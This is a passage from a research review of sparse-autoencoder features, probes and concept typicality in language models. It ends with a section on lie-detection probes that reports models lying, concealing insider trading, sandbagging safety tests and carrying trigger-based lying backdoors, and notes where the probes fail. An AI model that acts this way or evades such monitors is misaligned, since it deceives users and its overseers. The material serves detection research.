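A feature that is silent at one layer may have fired at an earlier one. To check, the researchers applied the SAE from the layer where a feature was silent to the activations at all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, few of the features silent in early layers had fired before, but the share rose to about 60% in the middle layers and fell again in later ones. It was about 40% throughout Llama and about 80% in Mistral, although Mistral had SAEs for only a few layers.

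In most Gemma models, the lost features that had fired at an earlier layer had usually fired on the noun itself. The model may have represented the property, used it and then stopped representing it, in which case the SAE was applied to the wrong layer. This explanation assumes that a direction means the same thing in different layers, which may not always be true. It also doesn't account for the many lost features that had not fired at any earlier layer.

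#### Did their scores fade or turn negative?

The second check used each lost feature's pre-activation, which is its score before the threshold is applied. If the threshold is 2, scores of 0.5 and −9 both leave the feature inactive, but 0.5 suggests that the activations barely point along the feature's direction, while −9 suggests that they point strongly away from it. Bolik and colleagues counted a score as near zero if it was no further from zero than the threshold, and as negative if it was below that range.

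In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had near-zero scores on the noun, and few had negative scores. For these features, the adjective seems to have weakened the signal without reversing it. But nearly all the lost features in Mistral had negative scores, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

#### Is this absorption?

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause of these losses. In absorption, a more specific feature would take over when the adjective appears, just as the "short" feature took over from the S feature. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same losses as other SAEs.

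All the Matryoshka SAEs in this comparison came from Gemma 3 models, and all the others came from GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. Since no model had both kinds, differences between the models could have hidden a benefit of the Matryoshka design.

Phrases like "yellow shovel" are rare, which is probably a better reason for doubt. Templeton and colleagues found that a name usually gets its own feature only if it is common relative to the size of the dictionary. Few SAEs would have a feature for yellow shovels. A broader feature, perhaps for coloured objects, could still absorb part of the noun's features. Researchers could test this by checking whether the newly active features contain the directions of the silent ones, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

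Another possible cause is interference. Feature directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could lower an unrelated feature's score by chance. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random feature directions to the activations for the bare noun. In some layers of the Gemma models, this silenced about as many features as real adjectives did. But in those models the random directions silenced features mainly in early and middle layers, while the number silenced by real adjectives grew with depth. Interference may contribute, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

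#### Which features went silent?

Many features that fire on a noun have nothing to do with what the noun means, so a loss rate of 50% doesn't mean that the model has lost half of what it represents about the shovel. The noun comes straight after "a" in "This is a shovel." but not in "This is a yellow shovel." A feature for nouns that come straight after an article would therefore count as lost, even though "shovel" means the same thing in both sentences.

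The researchers asked a language model to label the lost features. These labels predicted the features' activity less well than labels for the surviving features did, but the difference was small and inconsistent. This comparison does not estimate how many of the lost features concerned shovels or tools. To learn whether a shovel feature stays active when the word "yellow" is added, a researcher would have to find that feature and measure its activity.

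Even so, the experiment is a good reason to check more than one layer. Someone who checked a feature only at layer 15 might conclude that the model had not represented a property, even though the same feature had fired on the same word at layer 10.

### Pet fish and wooden spoons

People often don't treat the meaning of a phrase as the sum of its words. In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. Expecting "yellow shovel" to keep all the features of "shovel" assumes that concepts do add up in this way.

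This was a problem for a simple rule from fuzzy logic, which gives a combination the lower of its two scores. If a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.4 as a pet fish, whereas people would rate it as a very typical one. Combining the typical attributes of pets and fish doesn't work either. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, and a typical fish lives wild in a sea or river, but none of this is true of a pet fish.

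Adjectives can also change attributes that they don't mention. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben reported in 1988 that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. People know that wooden spoons are mostly for cooking, and they adjust their idea of the spoon's size to fit. *Concepts and Categorization*, a survey of the psychology of concepts, gives the example of a "trout flashlight", a phrase that people have to work out from scratch. It is presumably a flashlight for catching trout, although in another context it might have a picture of a trout on it.

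Some features should turn off when a phrase becomes more specific. "This is a fish" might activate features for the sea, fishing and dinner, but a model that understood "pet fish" should activate none of them for that phrase. Even "yellow shovel" may suggest a plastic beach toy more than a steel tool.

Bolik and colleagues limited this problem by choosing simple adjectives, but they did not ask people how much each adjective changed their idea of the noun. Their premise is correct as a claim about category membership, since yellow shovels are shovels. A feature that detects shovels should therefore remain active when the adjective is added. Features for attributes of typical shovels need not remain active, and the loss rate counts both kinds together.

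### Typicality ratings for odd numbers

If the direct test were done and a bird feature fired more strongly on robins than on penguins, this would not show that the model's concept of a bird has a fuzzy boundary. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) showed in three experiments that people judge some odd numbers to be better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition.

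Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman repeated Rosch's experiments with four ordinary categories (sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables) and four that seem to have exact definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures). In the first experiment, people rated some members of all eight categories as better examples than others. In the second, people were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category, in both kinds of category.

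The participants may really have thought that some numbers are odder than others, so in the third experiment the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. These participants said that it is not a matter of degree for categories such as odd numbers, but then still gave those categories graded ratings.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have a core, which determines what belongs to it, and a quick procedure for identifying instances, which works better on some instances than on others. For "odd number", the core would be leaving a remainder when divided by two. Typicality ratings and response times may reflect the quick procedure and reveal little about the core.

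The same reasoning applies to features. A feature that fires more strongly on 7 than on 4,513 may still have an exact boundary, firing on every odd number and no even ones. A feature that fires equally strongly on all odd numbers would show no typicality effect but would still represent odd numbers. A bird feature that fired equally strongly on penguins and robins would in one respect detect birds better than most people, who take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird.

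This limits what the low correlations can show. Shani and colleagues write that models' representations "miss the prototype structure that makes categories cognitively useful". Their data do show that the models' similarities are ordered differently from people's ratings, but a model can sort birds from other animals perfectly without ranking the birds in the order people do.

Few concepts that interest researchers are as well defined as odd numbers, however. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attempts to define the verb "paint". Covering something with paint isn't enough, because an exploding paint factory doesn't paint the people it splashes. Nor is it enough for a person to do the covering, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint hasn't painted their shoes. Even covering something intentionally isn't enough, because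 Michelangelo did that to a ceiling, and Fodor would say he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not the ceiling itself. For a concept like this, no definition is available to decide which of a feature's misses are errors, so researchers have to rely on people's judgements about particular cases.

### Asked for a tree, models say oak

Typicality is much easier to see in what models write. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and repeated each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools, and rose 92% of the flowers.

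Parikh compared the models' answers with an older study in which American students listed as many members of each category as they could, using only the first that each student wrote down. Only 31% began their list of trees with oak. The most common answer had a larger share among the models than among the students in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies shared, with an average share of 69% against 36%. Parikh warns that this is not a matched experiment, since the models gave one word and the students wrote lists. Counting each model only once made little difference. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the top answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'.

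Models and students had the same top answer in only five of those 14 categories. Models also rarely gave some answers that were common among students. Oranges were the first fruit for 14% of students, but models named them only three times in 828 answers. The models didn't simply pick the most common word, either. "Potato" is more frequent in text than "carrot", but carrots made up 92% of the vegetables they named and potatoes under 1%.

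Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, found a similar effect in word associations. They gave three models 490 words and asked 100 times for the first words that came to mind. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand", and people gave 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the three models, said "sand" every time. The researchers compare this model to a single prototypical person. The two smaller models' answers were more varied but less typical of people's.

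Models strongly favour typical examples in their answers, yet their activations hardly follow typicality ratings. This is partly because the two measurements run in opposite directions. "Name a tree" starts from the category and asks for an instance, while a tree feature has to detect the category from an instance. A model that always answers "oak" may still correctly classify a ginkgo as a tree.

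Training also exaggerates the preference in a model's answers. Parikh tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from different stages of its training. Before it learned to follow instructions, 23% of its answers matched the favourites of the 105 models. After training on example conversations, 54% did. Some of the rise came from learning to answer the question at all. When Parikh had the model rank the most common answers by probability, it put the favourite first in 68% of categories both before and after this training, so the preference was already there. Most of the models that Shani and colleagues compared had not had this kind of training.

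*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested preference without requiring a single answer, using 187 Italian categories. It compared the probabilities models assigned to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the example people produced most readily and one with the example they produced least readily. Models favoured the typical example less reliably in categories for which people had listed many examples. According to the paper, earlier studies had found only moderate correlations between models' typicality judgements and people's. So the extreme preference for oak may be due in large part to requiring a single answer.

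This preference matters when a language model writes the test sentences for a feature, because the sentences may favour typical instances even more than lists that people write from memory do. Asking for unusual examples helps only a little. When Parikh asked 44 of the models to name an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but 44% of the answers were durian. A test set based on a published list, such as Rosch's list of birds, would avoid the problem.

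## Possible and impossible events: a direction that follows a graded boundary

Although no one seems to have compared a bird feature with typicality ratings, researchers have run a similar test on another category, possible events. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in language models' activations that separate four classes of event:

- **Probable:** possible and commonplace, such as chilling a drink using ice.
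- **Improbable:** possible but not commonplace, such as chilling a drink using snow.
- **Impossible:** contrary to a law of nature, such as chilling a drink using fire.
- **Inconceivable:** too confused to be true in any world, such as chilling a drink using yesterday.

The first two classes are the typical and atypical members of the category "possible event". Snow is an atypical member, like a penguin among birds, and fire is not a member, just as a bat is not a bird. A direction that covered only typical instances would group snow with fire, so the contrast between improbable and impossible events is the hardest and most informative.

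The sentences come from *Shades of Zero* (2025), in which Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 phrases such as "chilling a drink using", each with one probable, one improbable, one impossible and one inconceivable ending. They asked 149 Americans to sort the sentences into these four classes. Each person saw one ending per phrase, so about 37 people judged each sentence. Participants chose the intended class 96% of the time for probable events, 83% for inconceivable ones, 63% for impossible ones and 55% for improbable ones.

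Most of the disagreement was between neighbouring classes. People often called improbable events probable (36% of answers) and impossible events nonsense (24%), but those answers still matched the researchers' on whether the event could happen. On that question alone, people agreed with the researchers in 91% of answers about improbable events and 87% about impossible ones. The boundary of "possible" is therefore fairly firm for these sentences, though not completely sharp.

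### Building directions from pairs

Lepori and colleagues paired sentences that differed only in their endings, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using fire". For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, then averaged the differences:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the two sentences in pair $i$, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $h$ gives the model's activations at the sentence's final full stop. The subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, including the drink. Averaging then weakens what is specific to one pair, such as the heat of the fire, and leaves what the pairs have in common.

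The researchers calculated a separate direction for each pair of classes, at whichever layer worked best on held-out sentence pairs. To test a direction on a new sentence pair, they checked which sentence projected further along it. Guessing would be right half the time.

### Impossible for a different reason

In the original sentences, impossible events break the laws of physics, as in baking a cake inside a freezer, and inconceivable events have an abstract thing where a physical one is needed, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. A direction built from these sentences might detect only unsuitable materials and temperatures, just as a probe trained on robins and sparrows might detect garden wildlife rather than birds. More sentences of the same kind would not reveal this, so the test must include events that are impossible for some other reason.

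Lepori and colleagues therefore tested the same directions, without recalculating them, on three other datasets. One included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. In the other two, the inconceivable sentences gave an object a role that only a living thing can have, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." Wings and freezers have little in common except that both make the event impossible, so a direction that works for both probably reflects something closer to the whole concept.

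In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. They also did better than random directions and the main directions along which activations vary in ordinary text. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that they were roughly 85% accurate even for classes as similar as improbable and impossible.

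However, only the dataset with the biological examples contains events labelled impossible, so the evidence for transfer on that hardest contrast comes from one dataset. All the sentences were also short and simple, and *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that directions for other concepts do not always transfer cleanly to new phrasings.

The results were much less clear in the six models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their directions transferred worse, and sentence probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the directions did. Even so, these models had directions that could pick out inconceivable events among the original sentences. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the small models have no single direction that covers both kinds of nonsense (the cake in a sigh and the laptop that buys a teacher) reliably.

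The contrast between improbable and impossible was also the last to appear. As models got larger, layers deeper and training longer, the directions first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, and then probable from improbable. Someone who looked at too small a model or too early a layer could find a direction that handled the ice and fire examples but not the snow example.

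### Predicting how people divide

So far, Lepori and colleagues had used their own labels as the right answers. In their third study, they used people's answers instead and tried to predict what share of people would put each event in each class.

They gave each sentence three coordinates, its projections onto the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable directions. Sentences of the same class tended to cluster together in this space, and people disagreed more about those that lay between clusters. A logistic regression turned the coordinates into predicted shares. When people had only two choices, possible or impossible, the formula was

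$$P(\text{possible}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3)}}$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the projections. The constant $b$ and the weights $w$ came from people's answers to all the other sentences in the dataset, so the regression never saw the answers it had to predict.

One set of examples shows how this works at the boundary. The last column gives the same kind of regression based on sentence probability, and all the model figures are for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

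| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The directions put the three events in the right order, with the disputed one in the middle. Reversing the prediction formula gives weighted sums of 2.75 for hours, 0.71 for days and −1.10 for years. These sums fall in two steps of similar size, with no sudden drop where an event stops being possible. The predictions are less extreme than people's answers, though, and the 0.25 predicted for years is a poor estimate of 0.05. Sentence probability hardly distinguishes the three events and ranks five days as the most possible.

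The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the results for whole datasets matter more. A method could correlate well with people's answers just by getting the clear cases right, so Lepori and colleagues also measured the average squared error and compared the predicted and actual entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 bit if people split evenly between two classes, so this comparison shows whether the method predicts which sentences divide people. The three directions generally beat sentence probability, random directions and the main directions of variation on all these measures.

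The directions predict how many people will say "possible", but they don't explain why people disagree. Five days without sleep is possible, since the American student Randy Gardner went eleven days in 1963–64. Some of the 47% who called it impossible may not have known this, and others may have been unsure where the word's fuzzy boundary lies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this vagueness from ambiguity, in which a word has several meanings. "Impossible" could mean impossible for anyone or only for an ordinary person, and people who chose different meanings would disagree even if each meaning had a sharp boundary. A score of 0.67 could reflect any of these causes.

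The direction at the boundary is also hard to interpret. Projections onto the probable–improbable direction correlated mainly with how likely people thought an event was, and projections onto the impossible–inconceivable direction with how easy a sentence was to picture. Projections onto the improbable–impossible direction correlated with both, and with how grammatical and sensible the sentence seemed. This direction may partly measure general strangeness, which usually rises as events become less possible.

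Removing any of the three directions made the predictions for the four-class data significantly worse, so a single scale of strangeness would not account for all the results. For the simpler choice between possible and impossible, removing any one direction made no significant difference. But the researchers removed only one at a time, so this does not show that a single direction would be enough.

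### Why output probabilities do worse

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the probabilities that dozens of models gave to possible and impossible sentences, and found that the models often preferred the impossible ones. Much depended on whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." as examples:

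| Possible but atypical ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible sentence was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| patient (related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97% |
| guest (unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 75% |
| patient (related) | medication (related) | 73% |
| guest (unrelated) | medication (related) | 17% |

No model got more than 43% of the English pairs right in the last condition. Size did not help, since no model in a family with up to 12 billion parameters did better than chance in that condition at the end of training.

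Both findings can be true because a model's output combines many factors into one probability. As a simplified example, suppose each ending gets one score for how possible it makes the event and another for how well it suits the topic. If "guest" scores 2 and 0, and "medication" scores 0 and 3, then "medication" has the higher total even though "guest" correctly scores higher on possibility. If the activations contain the two scores separately, a direction can capture possibility without topic fit.

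Lepori and colleagues tested this on English sentences from the same source. Their directions reliably separated the pairs in which a related word made the event absurd and an unrelated word did not, while sentence probabilities were systematically misleading. But Lepori and colleagues classed the absurd sentences as inconceivable, because medication is not the kind of thing that can discover anything, whereas Michaelov and colleagues called them impossible. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the improbable–impossible direction. The main directions of variation also did well on these pairs but failed when both sentences contained the same words in a different order. Only the directions built from contrasts did well on both tests.

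Output probabilities are also of some use. Hu and colleagues found that, on average, these probabilities fell steadily from probable to inconceivable events in all five neural models they tested, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. The probabilities fail mainly when the description of an impossible event contains words that often appear together.

### Differences from an SAE feature

Lepori and colleagues supplied the divisions themselves, whereas an SAE has to find its own in the activations. Their pairs included snow and fire, so the atypical members of the category helped define the direction. Their method is therefore more like a probe, and it doesn't show whether an SAE would learn a feature for the distinction or whether the model uses it.

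The researchers offer some preliminary evidence that the model uses this direction. When they added the direction for impossible events to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, the model's completions of "Someone measured the furniture using a" changed from tape measures and rulers to telescopes and microscopes. Other completions hardly changed in the intended way. The researchers measured success by how low a probability the unmodified model assigned to the new text, but adding a random direction might also lower that probability.

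Directions also keep weak values that an SAE's threshold would remove. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a common assumption about how models represent concepts. Under this assumption, activations are a sum of directions, as in an SAE's reconstruction, but each direction's coefficient can be any positive or negative number. An event with a coefficient near zero still falls between the clear cases, whereas an SAE feature could be zero for both that event and the clear negatives. This makes directions better suited to borderline cases, although a monitor that has to raise an alarm still needs a cut-off.

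The regression is another difference, because its weights come from human answers. Lepori told Brown University that when people split evenly, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well", but the regression produced that probability. It used people's answers to other sentences to convert each sentence's position in the model into a probability. The human data cannot explain the whole result, because the same fitting procedure did worse with random directions. The comparison with sentence probability favored the directions, however, because they gave the regression three numbers per sentence and sentence probability gave it only one.

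Rarity is a less likely explanation here than for a feature that misses penguins. Lepori and colleagues describe the four classes as about equally frequent in ordinary text. In Hu and colleagues' counts, the inconceivable endings are more common than the others, so a direction that only detected rare words would tend to put inconceivable events at the wrong end.

### Other graded directions

A larger model also has directions that respond by degrees. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words from short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters with those emotions. The researchers then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the activations increased along the "afraid" direction and decreased along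 the "calm" one. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found the same kind of response to numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

The direction can respond to an overdose without the stories mentioning painkillers, so this is also a kind of transfer. But the experiment measured how the direction responded to the dose, not whether that response agreed with people's judgments. To match the study of possible events, researchers would have to ask people at what dose they would become afraid and check whether the projections predicted how their answers divided.

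Other work on borderline cases has looked at models' answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models label texts and found that the models disagreed much more on the texts that divided people. Disagreement among several models can therefore reveal a borderline case that a single model's definite answer may hide. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a model turned instructions containing vague words such as "slightly" into numerical settings, and it treated several of the words alike. The experiment did not examine the activations, so the model may have represented differences between the words that did not appear in its settings.

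## Lies and honesty

People could usually judge from the sentence alone whether an event was possible, but they can't tell that way whether a speaker is lying. A detector that relies on wording will fail whenever a liar and an honest speaker use the same words.

### What people count as a lie

In *Prototype semantics*, the linguists Coleman and Kay (1981) proposed that the best example of a lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of present and absent elements, and asked people whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. They combined the two answers into a score from 1 (surely not a lie) to 7 (surely a lie).

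Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, adapted the stories for 102 Indonesian speakers, with these average scores:

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Score in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate the cake says he didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest praises a dull party to be polite, not expecting belief | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| A boy off to play video games tells his mother he will pass the cookie store, which has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
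| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl fakes illness to avoid a test and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend says, truly, that he has been ill, but she met him last night | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| A man with football tickets calls in sick and turns out to have food poisoning | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
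| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

If "lie" has a prototype rather than a classical definition that a story either meets or doesn't, each added element should make a story more of a lie. The eight stories form 19 pairs in which one story has all the elements of the other and at least one more. hellog's *#2684. 「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a Japanese blog post, quotes Coleman and Kay's conclusion that in all 19 pairs most people gave the higher score to the story with more elements. To rank the elements, Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in exactly two of them, such as one whose only element is the speaker's belief that the statement is false and one whose only element is the intent to deceive. For their English speakers, belief mattered most, then intent, then actual falsity.

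That order does not hold everywhere. In the Indonesian scores, the four stories with a false statement average 5.4 and the four with a true one average 2.3, a difference of 3.1 points. The same calculation gives 1.4 points for intent and 0.7 for belief. American, Arabic and Hungarian speakers had rated the nurse's mistake between 1.94 and 2.97, far below the Indonesian 4.59. Adha also reviews studies in which speakers of Japanese and of two Mayan languages, Tzeltal and Mopan, gave most weight to falsity. *The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 2012) traces the meaning of the English word to cultural models of how people exchange information, which would explain why the concept varies between cultures.

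*The Truth about Lying* (Turri and Turri, 2015) objected to Coleman and Kay's method because the stories differ in more than the three elements, the participants knew what the study was about, and nothing guarded against people's tendency to agree with a question. The two stories about pretended illness illustrate the first problem. Their plots are nearly the same, and a reader could easily think the man with the tickets meant to deceive his boss, although Coleman and Kay counted that story as lacking intent.

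Turri and Turri wrote closely matched stories instead. In one, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house but says she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. When people could answer only yes or no, 78% said Jacob lied. When another group could also choose "tried to tell a lie but failed", 88% chose it, and only 5% said he had succeeded in lying. In a third experiment, 10% said that Jacob "actually did lie", compared with 90% when his statement was false. So even in English, most people may call a statement a lie only if it is false, which they couldn't show by answering yes or no.

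People also disagree about half-truths, like that of the woman with the ex-boyfriend. Adha describes a study in which a boy names one of his three homework assignments and doesn't mention the others, and 78% of participants accepted that one can lie by omission. But in another study, participants mostly did not call it a lie in 11 of 15 cases where a speaker used a true statement to suggest something false. No answer key can settle whether a detector is wrong about such cases, just as none can settle whether bookends are furniture.

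Researchers who build lie detectors for language models usually avoid the problem by choosing a narrow definition. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues say a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its beliefs to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition relies on the element that English speakers rank first, and it excludes both honest mistakes and misleading truths like the woman's answer about her ex-boyfriend.

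### A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe is trained on pairs of examples. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other, and supply the same beginning of an answer in both, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe learns to identify from the model's activations which instruction it received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each answer, so the remaining text usually doesn't show whether the sentence ends up true or false.

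The two answers in a pair have the same words, so the probe can't succeed by learning which words liars use. But the researchers wrote both answers, so the model hasn't chosen to lie in either. The researchers hope that the change in activations after a dishonest instruction also appears when a model lies without being told to.

The first results were encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on models that hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. But the probe sometimes flagged entirely honest answers, and later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

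### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench to test detectors on more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. The lies differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, list how a probe trained on instruction pairs scores on five of the datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. The benchmark's own probe uses the activations at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained another by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the model:

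| The lie | Lies among responses | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Answering factual questions falsely because the prompt encourages it | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hiding insider trading | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
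| Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The other two datasets come from models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie. One model denies knowing the user's gender, and the other answers falsely when the prompt contains a trigger. These models may not always be lying in the benchmark's sense. Al Zami and colleagues cite Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned to lie often do not hold the belief they deny.

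All five lies in the table are false statements that the model believes to be false, so most people would probably accept them as clear examples. Yet the probe's AUROC at layer 20 ranges from 1.00 to 0.12. The gaps in its coverage seem to depend on the circumstances in which the model lies, and have no obvious relation to how typical people would find each lie.

An AUROC of 0.12 is far worse than guessing, so the probe separates the two groups but ranks them backwards. Reversing the probe would raise this score to 0.88 but lower the score for convincing a user of something false from 1.00 to 0. Moving to layer 40 corrects the ranking of the denials but reverses the ranking of the insider-trading lies. Someone who tested only one layer would reach the wrong conclusion about what the other could detect.

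The layer-40 probe catches none of the 139 denials at the benchmark's threshold, despite its AUROC of 0.94. The benchmark sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the answers to ordinary instructions. The lies mostly score higher than the honest answers in their own dataset, but they all score below this threshold.

### Matching the probe to the lie

How well a probe detects lies depends on the circumstances of the lie and on how researchers describe deception to the model when they train the probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the answers, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions accounted for 71.0%.

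They wrote 16 pairs of instructions that each targeted one type of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff, concealment or an overt lie. Seven more pairs were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and another 34 varied how the instructions described honesty and dishonesty. They tested the probes on ten datasets from earlier work, including Liars' Bench and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say at other times.

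These are some of the AUROCs for the default probe and for the best of the targeted ones:

| Dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
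| Average over all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe is nearly perfect at detecting blatant lies that the prompt asks for, but worse than guessing on lies about known facts told under pressure. The probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure did best on the second kind. No single probe did nearly as well on all the datasets. Natarajan and colleagues chose one probe for its average score on separate examples, and it reached 0.721 over the ten datasets, only 0.032 above the default.

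Some of the gain from targeted probes would appear even if the probes differed only by chance, because the researchers picked each dataset's best probe after seeing how all of them scored on it. To check whether the choice was stable, they split each dataset in half, chose the best of the 16 probes on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. For the known facts under pressure, they picked the same probe in nine of ten random splits. The choice of probe is therefore fairly stable, but it still requires labelled lies of the right kind.

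A developer would usually have to choose the probe in advance. Natarajan and colleagues simulated this by generating a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 types and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the type of lie therefore helps, but a probe for another type often works better.

The probes' scores may explain this. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies all correlated with one another at 0.84 or higher. Nine other types, including concealment, bluffing, overt lies, partial truths and impersonation, formed two looser groups, and counterfeiting belonged to no group. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a few directions underlie the 16 named types of deception. On this account, deception looks more like a family resemblance category than one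 with a single shared attribute.

Natarajan and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. The prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond when an answer conflicts with the model's assigned role, and that the other probe more closely tracks whether the answer is correct. Either probe could pass for an honesty probe on a test where role and truth never conflict.

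#### Is the information there?

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. So even where the default probe fails, the activations contain information that separates the lies from the honest answers. The failure comes from the probe's direction, much as the gap in the S feature came from the SAE rather than the language model.

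A probe trained and tested on the same kind of example can use anything that differs between the honest and dishonest examples, such as the length of the answers, so the information it uses may not be about honesty. The high scores show that a good detector exists for each dataset, but the ten detectors may have nothing in common.

### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

The cases people find least typical of lying, such as leaving something out, need their own dataset. Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, which has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one says everything is normal and mentions a rise in usage.

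In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used DolusChat to test whether the kind of lie in the training data matters. They expected fabrications to be easier to separate from honest answers than omissions and exaggerations, which are less direct. They trained probes on one kind of lie at a time, on all three, or on none, and tested each probe on four Liars' Bench datasets.

Their expectation failed, because no kind of training was best throughout. These were the best choices at an early layer and at one about two-thirds of the way through the model:

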